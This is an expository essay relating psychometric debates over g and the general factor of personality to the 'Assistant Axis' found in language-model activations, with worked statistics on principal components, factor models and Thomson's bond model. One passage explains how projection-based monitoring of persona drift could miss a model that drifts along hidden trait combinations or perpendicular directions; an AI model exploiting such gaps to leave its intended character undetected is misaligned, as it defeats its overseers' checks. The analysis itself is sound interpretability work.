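# What the debates over g and the general factor of personality imply for the Assistant Axis in language models

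## What does it mean to treat a first factor as a real thing?

A first factor is a single number that summarises a set of measurements which tend to rise and fall together. In the standard example, a class sits six examinations, the pupils who do well in one mostly do well in the others, and a psychologist combines the six marks into one score for each pupil. To treat that score as a real thing is to claim that it measures general intelligence, and that general intelligence produced the marks. This claim goes beyond the arithmetic, which only summarises the marks. Psychologists have argued over such claims for more than a century, first about ability and later about personality.

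People who study language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now face the same question. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) prompted three such models to play 275 characters, from editor to ghost. The largest single difference among the models' internal representations of these characters was roughly how close each one came to the models' usual persona, the helpful AI Assistant. One possible explanation is that a model contains a single quantity, "Assistant-ness", that makes it behave as the Assistant does. Psychologists, working with much simpler material, developed most of the distinctions needed to judge that explanation.

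### Correlations and Spearman's "something"

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1, a pupil's standing on one test determines their standing on the other. At 0, knowing one score doesn't improve a straight-line prediction of the other. At −1, the pupils' order on one test is reversed on the other.

The argument over ability began in 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. One of the groups he studied was thirty-three boys at a preparatory school. He compared their ranks in four school subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. The figures for pitch and music come from the twenty-two boys who were taking music lessons. The correlations below are Spearman's, and the last two rows come from modern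 calculations on them.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| *Loading on first principal component* | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| *Loading on one common factor* | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

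All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and it appears whenever they give a varied set of mental tests to a large group of people. Spearman also saw that Classics correlates most strongly with the other measures, and that the correlations in each column decrease in the same order, except for one pair.

Spearman inferred a cause from this pattern by correcting for measurement error. A noisy test correlates with other tests less than it should, so he divided each observed correlation by a figure reflecting how well repeated measures of the same thing agreed. At a village school, ratings of the children's intelligence correlated with tests of their senses at only 0.38 on average. The intelligence ratings agreed with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25, and dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 gives slightly more than 1. A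 second method gave 1.04, a variant of it gave 0.96, and he averaged the results to 1.00. He concluded that what the intelligence ratings had in common was identical to what the sensory tests had in common. He wrote that "there really exists a something" that one may provisionally call General Intelligence, which he later labelled g.

Spearman checked his correction formula with a shooting trial. A man and a woman fired at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the formula correctly raised this to 1.00, since both had aimed at the same bands. The trial shows that the formula returns 1 when there is one common target, but not what else might make it return 1. Spearman knew beforehand that the shooters shared a target, but nobody had observed a common cause behind the schoolchildren's correlations. He was more careful about this than some of his successors.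 He attributed the correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left its nature outside the scope of the paper.

### Weighted sums and unseen causes

Two different calculations can turn a table like Spearman's into one number per pupil. The simpler one is principal component analysis. Put all six marks on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and form a weighted sum:

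score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

The first principal component is the weighted sum of marks that spreads the pupils out as widely as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. For Spearman's table, the weights run from 0.46 for Classics down to 0.36 for music, and the resulting score captures about 68 percent of the total variance, a measure of spread. A test's loading is its correlation with that score. The score involves nothing hidden, since anyone can calculate it from the marks and the weights. Every table of correlations has a first component, even one made from random marks.

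Common factor analysis starts from a guess about something nobody has observed. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, gives its basic equation, which for test number i is

xᵢ = λᵢθ + εᵢ

Here θ is the pupil's standing on the unseen factor, λᵢ is the loading of the test on that factor, and εᵢ is everything peculiar to the test, including error. The strict one-factor version also assumes that the leftover parts are uncorrelated, so the correlation between any two tests must equal the product of their loadings, a prediction that can turn out false. In Spearman's table, the loadings of Classics and mathematics predict a correlation of 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72, and he observed 0.70. For French and pitch, the predicted correlation is 0.59 and the observed one is 0.65. The fit is decent but not exact. The factor accounts for about 63 percent of the variance, less than the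 component does, because it leaves each test some variance of its own.

The last two rows of the table rank the six tests identically and differ by less than a tenth on every test. Because the results are so close, it is easy to compute a component, then talk about it as if it were a factor, and then as if it were a cause. But even a properly fitted factor does not establish a cause. When one factor fits badly, analysts usually add narrower factors beneath it and keep the general one. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* therefore quotes van Bork and colleagues, who remark that any dataset with a positive manifold will support a general factor model "whether or not a general factor underlies the data".

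### Cause, index or network

A first factor might stand for a common cause of the scores. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate this interpretation with a set of cheap thermometers. None is accurate, but their readings rise and fall together from place to place because temperature drives them all, and a factor extracted from the readings recovers the temperature. Psychologists call this kind of model reflective because the scores reflect the factor.

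In a formative model, by contrast, the scores make up the factor. A consumer price index, for example, summarizes the prices of bread, rent and fuel. It rises because they rise, and it doesn't cause them to rise. A principal component is formative by construction, since it is just a weighted sum of the data.

In a network model, the measured things affect one another and have no common source. *Psychological Network of Stress, Coping and Social Support in an Aboriginal Population* gives the example of a person whose poor sleep makes them tired, whose tiredness lowers their mood, and whose low mood makes them sleep worse. The symptoms occur together because they cause one another, and "depression" is a label for this loop. Van der Maas and his co-authors apply the idea to ability: a growing vocabulary helps a child reason, and better reasoning helps the child learn words.

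The interpretations differ in what they imply about interventions. Heating a room raises the reading on every thermometer in it, but putting one thermometer in ice does not change the others. Misprinting a price index does not change what shops charge. If the network account is right, treating insomnia should also relieve tiredness and low mood. Correlations alone may not distinguish these cases. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a network with equal links between all its parts implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

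### Three claims inside "g is real"

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes that most psychometric models treat g reflectively, as a real attribute that causes test performance. But not all psychologists who say g is real mean this, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between weaker and stronger claims.

The weakest claim is that the pattern recurs, and it does. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* counts the positive manifold among the most replicated findings in psychology, and g typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in intelligence tests. Critics of g as a cause accept that the pattern recurs, since they are trying to explain it in another way.

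Or the claim may be that g predicts outcomes. Scores on it predict school achievement, job performance, income and length of life. Some researchers claim only that g is useful, whatever it is. Revelle would like more psychologists to judge their measures by usefulness, and he regards factors as "convenient fictions" for organising correlations. But a measure can predict outcomes without reflecting a single cause. A price index, for example, helps to forecast wage demands even though it is a summary of many prices.

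The thermometer picture requires that one property, varying from person to person, causes the scores. The factor's recurrence and its ability to predict outcomes don't establish this. Van der Maas and his co-authors complain that after a century of research there is no consensus on where g comes from, and its best-known defender, Arthur Jensen, described it only as "a biologically based variable". They also warn that a factor describes differences between people, which may reveal little about how any one person's mind works. Hours of practice may explain why some people play chess better than others without explaining how anybody chooses a move. Similarly, one general factor in test scores does not imply one general-intelligence module in the brain. Inferring the module from the factor without further evidence is reification, which means treating a statistical summary as a thing.

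A factor can also have a dominant cause and still be mislabelled. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of many language models on batteries of test tasks. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which appeared to be largely a proxy for model size. Size does help models score well, so the factor had a cause, but "general ability" would have been the wrong name for it.

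Personality research also has a first factor. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Musek coined the term "general factor of personality" (GFP) in a 2007 study of three samples, and looks back on the decade that followed in *The General Factor of Personality* (2017). People who score high on the GFP are emotionally stable, agreeable, conscientious, outgoing and open, and he calls it the scientific counterpart of the everyday contrast between a "good" and a "difficult" personality. He considers it a substantive trait, but his critics suspect that it comes from the way people fill in questionnaires. He also argues that it can be about as strong as g, though it is weaker in one of his own tables. The correlations among the five traits there range from almost zero to 0.44 in size,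 openness has a loading of only 0.16, and the first factor accounts for about 26 percent of the variance, compared with 63 percent in Spearman's table.

### A character inside a language model

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. The model passes each token through a stack of layers. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, has eighty layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of thousands of numbers called an activation.

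An activation can be pictured as a point in space. If the list held only two numbers, the point would lie on a sheet of paper, and a direction would be an arrow drawn on the sheet. For the activation (3, 1) and the arrow (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. This is the projection, which measures how far the point lies in the arrow's direction. Adding twice the arrow to the activation moves the point to (4.6, 2.2) and raises the projection to 5.0. The geometry is the same with thousands of numbers. Researchers call adding a direction to an activation "steering", and they have found directions that make a model more or less likely to show a given character trait.

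After this first stage of training, a model has no settled character. It has learned to imitate nearly anyone, because predicting the text of a novel or an internet forum requires imitating whoever is speaking. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model on curated conversations, reward the kinds of reply that people prefer, and sometimes train it to follow a written statement of how it should behave. This produces the default Assistant, the character that answers when nobody has asked for a different one. Anthropic, the AI company where several of Lu's co-authors work, compares the process to choosing one member of a huge cast and placing it centre stage. The company also acknowledges that the people who shape the Assistant do not fully know who it is, because its personality depends on countless associations in the training text.

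Lu and her co-authors averaged the activations for each prompted character and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. (The Assistant Axis, as they define it, is a closely related direction that they computed separately.) The leading component runs from characters such as the consultant and the reviewer at one end to the ghost and the bard at the other. As a principal component, it is a weighted sum of activations, computed without any hypothesis about a hidden cause. They began from the suspicion that the Assistant might correspond to "a direction or region of activation space", though a direction and a region are different things.

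One would expect a dominant first component in each of three cases. The Assistant may be one direction, in which case the model has something like a dial and the projection is its setting. It may instead be a bundle of features that training usually moves together: a formal tone, hedged answers, refusal of harmful requests, speaking as an AI, and keeping to the task. If these five vary among the characters and each pair correlates at 0.5, their first component will capture (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 of their variance, or 60 percent, whatever made them correlate. Or the Assistant may occupy a region. If the professional characters form one tight group and the ghosts and bards another, the first component will run between the groups and look like a scale, even if hardly any character sits in the middle.

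Developers who want to keep a model in character need to know which of these cases applies. Lu et al. use the projection on the axis to detect drift away from the Assistant, and they limit the drift by keeping the projection above a minimum. If the axis is a single dial, the projection is enough. If it is a bundle of traits, changes in two traits can cancel, so a model could become more formal and more willing to help with something harmful while the projection stays the same. And if the Assistant is a region, a model can leave it by moving perpendicular to the axis, which doesn't change the projection.

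## What is the Assistant Axis, and is it a first principal component?

Lu and colleagues computed two directions from the same recorded replies. One is the leading principal component of the prompted characters (role PC1). The other is the Assistant Axis, which they obtained by subtracting one average from another. The two point in roughly the same direction, and people often treat them as one, but the psychometric arguments about first factors apply directly only to role PC1.

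### From 275 characters to a few hundred vectors

The three models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, none of which was a frontier model. Lu and colleagues needed models that anyone can download because the method requires access to a model's activations.

The researchers drew up the list of 275 roles by going back and forth with another model, Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five system prompts (instructions a model receives before the conversation begins) for each role. One of the prompts for "programmer", for instance, describes a programmer who loves debugging. The researchers also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Each model answered every question under all five prompts for each role, giving 1,200 replies per role and 330,000 per model.

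Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, then judged how fully each reply was in character. A reply counted as full role-play if the model that wrote it took on the role and never mentioned being an AI. It counted as partial role-play if the model showed some attributes of the role but still identified itself as an AI. The researchers discarded replies in which the model refused or ignored the role.

For the replies they kept, they recorded the activations at the model's middle layer and averaged them over all the tokens to get role vectors. A role received a separate vector for each category, full or partial role-play, that contained at least ten of its replies, so "robot" could have both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. The 275 roles could therefore have produced 550 vectors, but they produced 448 in Gemma, 463 in Qwen and 377 in Llama.

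Averaging matters because the activations behind a single reply depend on the question and the wording as well as the character. Since all the characters faced the same questions, averaging removes much of that other variation and leaves what differs between characters. The filter makes this somewhat less effective. A role that qualified with ten replies out of 1,200 may have a vector based on only a handful of questions, yet that vector counts as much in the analysis as one based on a thousand replies.

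Each role can supply only one fully played vector, so at least 173 of Gemma's vectors, 188 of Qwen's and 102 of Llama's come from partial role-play, in which the model still called itself an AI. These vectors went into the same principal component analysis as the fully played ones. Some of role PC1 may therefore reflect the difference between an AI helping with a role and a fully played character. That difference is surely part of what it means to be like the Assistant, and sorting the replies into two categories will have sharpened it.

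### How much the first component captures

The characters correspond to the pupils in Spearman's table, and the thousands of numbers in an activation to the examinations. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role vector from each role vector before the analysis. They did not put the individual numbers on a common scale, as one would with examination marks, so the numbers that vary most influence the result most.

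| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| *Smallest share role PC1 could have* | 17.5% | 8.75% | 3.7% |

The last row follows from the one above it. Principal components are ordered from largest to smallest, so if four of them together explain 70 percent of the variance, the first must explain at least a quarter of that. Role PC1 must also explain less than 70 percent in every model, or one component would have been enough. These limits are wide, but they show that "leading component" means only that no other component is larger. In Llama especially, the characters differ in many ways that role PC1 doesn't capture.

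A similar experiment gives some idea of what is usual. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) put the same 240 questions to models playing 75 social roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. The first component captured 46 percent of the variance in Qwen 3 32B and 31 percent in Llama 3.1 70B. It ran from individuals to large institutions, with the default Assistant near the middle.

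All of these percentages describe differences among averages, so it is hard to compare role PC1 with g, whose usual 40 to 60 percent is a share of the variance in people's actual test scores. Lu and colleagues also looked at activations from 18,777 Assistant replies in a public collection of chats. The components of persona space accounted for between 19.4 and 33.6 percent of the variance in those activations, depending on the model. They suggest that the rest has to do with the content and syntax of the replies. Role PC1 is only one of these components, so its share of the variance must be smaller.

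### Where the default Assistant falls

Principal components have no inherent names, so Lu and colleagues named them by looking at the roles at either end, much as psychologists name a factor after the tests that load on it. They read role PC1 as running from role-playing to Assistant-like. The second component in Qwen and Llama runs from collective beings, such as the swarm and the hive, to individuals, such as the teenager and the procrastinator. In Gemma it runs from informal roles like the chef to systematic ones like the theorist.

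Someone else could read the same list for role PC1 as "fantastical to professional" or "poetic to prosaic". To test their own reading, the researchers needed to know where the Assistant falls. They collected another 1,200 replies to the same questions, using four system prompts that told the model to behave normally (one was "Respond as yourself") and a fifth run with no system prompt. They used the average activation over these replies to represent the default Assistant.

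They then placed the default Assistant on each of the ten leading components, on a scale where 0 is the lowest role and 1 the highest. On role PC1 it was within 0.03 of one end. On the other nine components it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the midpoint. The component analysis used only the role vectors, so the method did not guarantee that the Assistant would fall at an extreme. When they repeated the procedure with character traits instead of roles, the first component again had traits expected of the Assistant at one end.

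This is good evidence that role PC1 is related to the Assistant, but it doesn't show what the component measures. If role PC1 were a scale from fantastical to professional, the Assistant would still fall near one end, because it talks like a consultant.

One can look instead at which characters resemble the Assistant in all respects at once. Lu and colleagues compared the Assistant's activation directly with each role vector, and the closest roles are mostly different from those at the Assistant's end of role PC1:

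| | Five most extreme roles at the Assistant's end of role PC1 | Five roles most similar to the default Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer |
| Qwen | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator |
| Llama | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer |

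Only Llama's interpreter and reviewer appear in both columns. The generalist, which is close to the Assistant in all three models, isn't among the top five on role PC1 in any of them. Lists of five allow only a coarse comparison, and the roles in both columns are all sober and useful. Still, the roles furthest along role PC1 specialize in assessing things, while those most like the Assistant are all-rounders and go-betweens.

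### A difference of means

After finding the Assistant at one end of role PC1, Lu and colleagues defined a second direction:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the fully played role vectors

If activations had only two numbers, with the Assistant's average at (5, 2) and the characters' average at (2, 1), the axis would be the difference, (3, 1). The researchers computed one axis at every layer. In Qwen, traits towards the Assistant end include transparent, grounded and flexible, and traits towards the other end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic.

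Unlike principal component analysis, this calculation requires labels showing which replies are the Assistant's. The same method would work for any character. For example, subtracting the average of the other characters from the pirate would give a Pirate Axis. Since any character has such an axis, the discovery is that the Assistant's points in nearly the same direction as the largest difference among the characters, although "nearly" may not be the right word.

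The usual measure of agreement between two directions is their cosine. If each direction is represented by a vector of length 1, the cosine is the projection of one vector onto the other. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Lu and colleagues report that the cosine between the Assistant Axis and role PC1 is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. They call this high, and it is high compared with the cosine of two random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space, which would typically be about 0.01.

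But a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, the angle between north-east and east. By Pythagoras's theorem, about half of the arrow's squared length (0.71 × 0.71) lies along role PC1, and the other half is at right angles to it. At a layer where the cosine is 0.60, only 36 percent lies along role PC1.

That is enough for the two directions to rank two characters in opposite orders by how much they resemble the Assistant. For example, if role PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and the Assistant Axis is (0.71, 0.70), a character at (2, −1) scores 2 on role PC1 and 0.72 on the Assistant Axis, while a character at (1, 1) scores 1 on role PC1 and 1.41 on the Assistant Axis.

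The characters vary most along role PC1, by definition, so they also vary less along the Assistant Axis, but their variance along it must be at least half as large. The variance along any direction is an average of the components' variances, weighted by the squared cosine between that direction and each component. The axis has a cosine of 0.71 with role PC1, so role PC1's variance gets a weight of about 0.5.

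Noise in measuring the axis explains little of the gap between it and role PC1 in Qwen 3 32B. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis again in that model, using only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Two independent runs in English agreed at a cosine of 0.969, and the axis from their subset agreed with the published one at 0.964. With these figures, Spearman's correction for unreliable measurement raises the cosine between the axis and role PC1 only from 0.71 to 0.72. For noise to explain the whole gap, two runs of role PC1 would have to agree with each other at only about 0.52, which would itself be a serious problem.

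A difference of means can closely match a first component. Qin and colleagues subtracted the average of their small-scale roles from the average of their large-scale ones, and the result matched their first component at cosines of 0.96 to 0.98 in four models. Both groups were included in their component analysis and fell at opposite ends of the first component. Lu and colleagues may have found a gap because they didn't include the default Assistant among the roles they analysed.

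Role PC1 may therefore not capture some of what distinguishes the Assistant. If the Assistant has a feature that every fully played character lacks, that feature contributes to the difference between the Assistant and the average character, but not to the differences among those characters, which a principal component captures. Speaking as an AI is such a feature, because the judge counted a reply as full role-play only if the model didn't mention being an AI. The partly played roles bring some of this feature back into role PC1, though probably not all of it. Acting without any instruction to play a part may be another such feature.

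The closest counterpart to the Assistant Axis in psychology is a scale built to tell two known groups apart. In 1927 the American psychologist Edward Strong published a questionnaire about likes and dislikes for use in career guidance. To build a scale for engineers, he compared engineers' answers with those of men in general and gave weight to the items on which the two groups differed. A high score meant that a person answered like an engineer. Strong didn't have to assume that a single trait produced the answers, and the scale could work even if its items had nothing in common except that engineers tended to endorse them. The Assistant Axis makes a similar comparison, with the default Assistant in place of engineers and the average character in place of men in general.

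Psychologists judge a scale like Strong's by whether it sorts new people correctly and predicts what they will do, not by how much variance it captures or whether one common factor would fit its items. The standard objection to g, that a factor analysis cannot reveal a cause, therefore mostly doesn't apply to the Assistant Axis, which did not come from a factor analysis. But one of the more persuasive arguments for g, that the factor appears in the data without anyone setting up the calculation to find it, doesn't apply to the axis either, though it does apply to role PC1.

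### One name for two directions

Anthropic's summary of the research uses the name "Assistant Axis" in two ways. The main text gives the name to the leading component of persona space, while a figure caption defines the axis as a mean difference. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophy paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, identifies the Assistant Axis with the first principal component. The January preprint's abstract also describes the leading component as an "Assistant Axis". The abstract that Lu and colleagues published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, omits the leading component and reports only an Assistant Axis in the models' activation space.

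In the body of the preprint, Lu and colleagues distinguish the difference of means from the first principal component. They used the difference of means in their main experiments and recommend it for replications because the first component may not have the same meaning in every model. They found an exception in Llama 3.1 70B, the predecessor of one of their three main models. There, role PC1 did not clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the rest, and the default Assistant did not fall at one end. A difference of means can still be computed for that model, as it can for any other.

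Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single direction can capture the Assistant completely, and call the assumption that it corresponds to a linear direction "likely flawed". A model represents a property linearly if moving further in one direction always means having more of the property. Researchers have found many properties that behave like this, but some may not. If a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, no straight line would pass through all seven in order, and their average would lie in the empty middle. Lu and colleagues add that parts of the Assistant's character may be stored in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, without appearing explicitly in its activations. For example, a disposition to refuse an unusual request might not affect the answers to 240 questions that don't involve such a request.

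## How can a strong first factor arise without a single cause?

Role PC1 and g both attract attention because each accounts for more variance than any other component or factor. Critics of g have shown that this is weak evidence about causes. Positive correlations mathematically guarantee a leading component, and several mechanisms other than a general ability would make test scores correlate.

### What fixes the size of a first component

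Suppose that p tests each have a variance of 1 and that every pair correlates at r, where r is above zero. The tests are interchangeable, so the first component gives them all the same weight, 1/√p, which makes the squared weights add up to 1. The tests' own variances then contribute p × 1/p = 1 to the variance of the weighted sum. The correlations contribute r/p for each of the p(p − 1) ordered pairs, or (p − 1)r altogether. Since the total variance of the tests is p,

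share of the first component = [1 + (p − 1)r] / p

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.3, the first principal component accounts for 37 percent of the variance, and the other nine account for 7 percent each. Yet a correlation of 0.3 is modest. Pupils' marks on one test account for only 9 percent of the variance in their marks on another.

Correlations in real tables are unequal, but the formula often works well with their average. The fifteen correlations among the six measures in Spearman's table average 0.61. For that average, the formula gives 68 percent, which is the first component's actual share. The share therefore adds almost no information to the average correlation.

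The arithmetic also explains why every test has a positive weight. The variance of a weighted sum is

Σ wᵢ² + Σ wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different tests. If some weights were positive and others negative, pairs with opposite signs would subtract from the variance. Making all the weights positive would leave the squares unchanged and turn those subtractions into additions. The sum with the largest variance therefore cannot mix signs when all the correlations are positive. Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, cites the general form of this result, the Frobenius-Perron theorem. He compares finding a dominant factor among positively correlated tests to collecting large square numbers and discovering that none of them is prime.

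The theorem does not determine how large the first factor will be, so Shalizi, a statistician, ran simulations. He filled tables with random correlations and discarded any table that no real data could produce. From each remaining table, he generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people and fitted a single factor to them. He did this a thousand times for each setting.

| Variables | Range of the random correlations | Average variance explained by one factor |
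|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 47% |
| 6 | 0 to 1 | 43% |
| 5 | −1 to 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 0 to 0.5 | 29% |

These shares are similar to those that psychologists report for g, although no underlying ability produced the data. But a factor can account for much of the variance without explaining the correlations, so the shares don't show that a one-factor model fits random data. In Shalizi's first table, one factor explained 56 percent of the variance, but its loadings predicted a correlation of 0.52 between the first and fifth variables when the actual correlation was 0.24. A statistical test overwhelmingly rejected the one-factor model.

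### Do psychologists choose the tests that agree?

Shalizi also argues that the way psychologists select tests produces some of the positive correlations. When he dropped the variable with the weakest loading from his random table, the factor's share rose from 56 to 68 percent. A psychologist who pruned a battery of tests this way would strengthen its general factor without learning anything about minds. Shalizi suspects that something similar happens across the field, because a new test has to correlate with established ones, such as the Wechsler IQ scales, before psychologists accept it as a test of intelligence. They then cite the strong correlations among intelligence tests as evidence for g.

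The blogger Dalliard answers this charge in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* by citing test batteries whose designers ignored g or hoped to avoid it. The 1989 revision of the Woodcock-Johnson battery was designed to measure nine broad abilities, and its manual neglected any general factor. Yet all 29 subtests correlated positively with one another, with correlations ranging from 0.05 to 0.73. In a reanalysis by the psychologist John Carroll, most of the subtests loaded more heavily on g than on the ability they were meant to measure. The Cognitive Assessment System, which was built on a theory that rejects g, also produced a general factor, and it was statistically indistinguishable from that of a later Woodcock-Johnson battery.

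Tests from separate batteries also correlate positively with one another. In a study of twins raised apart, participants took three batteries containing 42 tests, and all 861 correlations were positive. Jean Piaget's tasks, which he designed to study stages of childhood rather than to rank children, also yielded a general factor, with loadings from 0.32 to 0.80. That sample overrepresented children with mild intellectual disabilities, which would have inflated the correlations. The closest to a counterexample is J. P. Guilford's 1964 report that up to a quarter of the correlations among his tests did not differ from zero. His subjects were mostly university students, and a narrow range of ability lowers correlations. When a later reanalysis corrected for this, all the correlations were positive.

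Dalliard has the stronger argument in this exchange. Selecting tests may strengthen g in a particular battery, but it can't easily explain positive correlations between batteries that different people designed for different purposes. Dalliard agrees, however, that positive correlations always yield a general factor as a matter of algebra, so we still need to explain why the tests correlate.

### Two abilities and a choice of axes

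It is tempting to suppose that if several separate abilities lay behind the tests, some pairs of tests would be unrelated. Eric Turkheimer (2007), in *The Fundamental Intuition*, shows why this is wrong. Imagine two completely independent abilities, h and i, and tests that each require some of both. Suppose that, on a standard scale,

test A = 0.96h + 0.28i
test B = 0.28h + 0.96i

Test A depends mainly on h and test B mainly on i, but their correlation is still 0.96 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.96 = 0.54. More tests of this kind would all correlate positively, as long as none rewarded people for lacking an ability. Turkheimer, a psychologist, thinks it reasonable to expect ability tests to meet this condition, since their questions have right answers. Positive correlations therefore don't establish a single underlying dimension, which defenders of g have to show separately.

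One can also describe the same two tests with a general factor. Let g = (h + i)/√2 and let d = (h − i)/√2, the difference between the two abilities on the same scale. Then

test A = 0.88g + 0.48d
test B = 0.88g − 0.48d

and the correlation is 0.88² − 0.48², which is again 0.54. Both tests now load heavily on g, although nothing about the people or their scores has changed. Statisticians call such a change of axes a rotation, and there are infinitely many to choose from. All of them reproduce the correlations equally well.

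The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this freedom central to his attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man*. He argued that if the same data support a general factor under one rotation and several separate abilities under another, the analysis can't have discovered the general factor. Turkheimer compares g to a line of longitude. Geographers need some meridian, and Greenwich serves well, but it doesn't mark a physical feature of the Earth. Researchers can likewise redraw the axes for any cloud of points with more than one dimension, including role vectors.

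Defenders of g reply that rotation only hides it. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone claimed to have found seven independent mental abilities. Spearman and Hans Eysenck responded that tests of these abilities still correlated and that Thurstone's data were compatible with g. If the rotated factors correlate with one another, analysing those correlations can place a general factor above them in a hierarchy. Thurstone later accepted that intelligence might be such a hierarchy.

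But finding a factor at the top of a hierarchy is no more a discovery than finding one at the bottom. Shalizi cites Wim Krijnen's proof that a top factor must exist if all the correlations are positive. In his own hypothetical example, verbal skill, spatial skill and problem-solving are located in separate parts of the brain, with separate genes and no transfer of training between them, but good nutrition and schooling might still improve all three. The top factor would then reflect the quality of a child's environment rather than a mental ability.

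Gould's objection that factor axes can be rotated is weaker than he made it seem, because every physical quantity can be described in other coordinates and still be real. The objection does shift the burden of proof to those who treat g as a cause. Choosing the axis with the most variance identifies g uniquely, but they need a further argument to show that causes lie along that axis.

### Thomson's independent elements

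Spearman had what looked like such an argument. If one factor causes all the correlations, each correlation is the product of two loadings. For any four tests, the product of the correlation between tests 1 and 3 and the correlation between tests 2 and 4 must then equal the product for the pairs 1–4 and 2–3, because both are the product of the same four loadings. The difference between the two products is called a tetrad difference, and it should be zero:

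r₁₃r₂₄ − r₁₄r₂₃ = 0

For Classics, French, pitch and music in Spearman's table, the products are 0.66 × 0.57 = 0.38 and 0.63 × 0.65 = 0.41. The condition that these products be approximately equal can fail, even though a first component always exists. It would usually fail in the example with abilities h and i if that example had four tests. Spearman treated near-zero tetrads, the differences between such products, as the distinguishing sign of a general factor.

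In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) used dice to imitate test scores and produced the same pattern without a single cause. He argued that Spearman's evidence was equally consistent with the presence or absence of a general ability. In the mature form of his model, the mind contains a very large number N of independent elements, which he called bonds. He deliberately left their nature open, so they could be inherited capacities, facts, habits or anything else that helps. Each test draws on a random fraction of the bonds, and a person's score is the sum of the bonds that the test uses.

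Let test i use a fraction pᵢ of the elements and test j a fraction pⱼ, and let each element vary among people with a variance of 1. Independent variances add up, so the scores have variances of pᵢN and pⱼN. Because the tests choose their elements independently, they can expect to share pᵢpⱼN of them. Only shared elements make the scores vary together, so the covariance is also pᵢpⱼN. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

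rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

If one test uses 500 of 1,000 elements and another uses 400, they share about 200. Their expected correlation is 200/√(500 × 400), or 0.45.

This correlation is the product of √pᵢ and √pⱼ, one number for each test, as Spearman's theory requires, so the tetrad condition holds. For example, four tests that use 90, 50, 40 and 10 percent of the elements have expected correlations between 0.20 and 0.67. For each of the three ways to divide the tests into two pairs, the product of the two pairs' correlations is 0.134. Someone who applied Spearman's criterion would infer a general factor, with loadings of 0.95, 0.71, 0.63 and 0.32, even though no element is more important than the rest or designed to take part in every test.

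Shalizi simulated a version of the model with eleven tests, the number in an older Wechsler battery. The tests drew on 2,766 independent abilities, of which 500 were available to more than one test and only three contributed to all eleven. A single factor described 48 percent of the variance in the scores of 1,000 simulated people, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, and the data comfortably passed a test for whether one factor was enough. This first run was unusually favourable, and the factor described 29 percent on average across a thousand repetitions. Shalizi doesn't offer the model as a serious theory of thinking. He notes that its scores fit a single factor too well, since real intelligence tests fail the one-factor test that his simulated ones passed.

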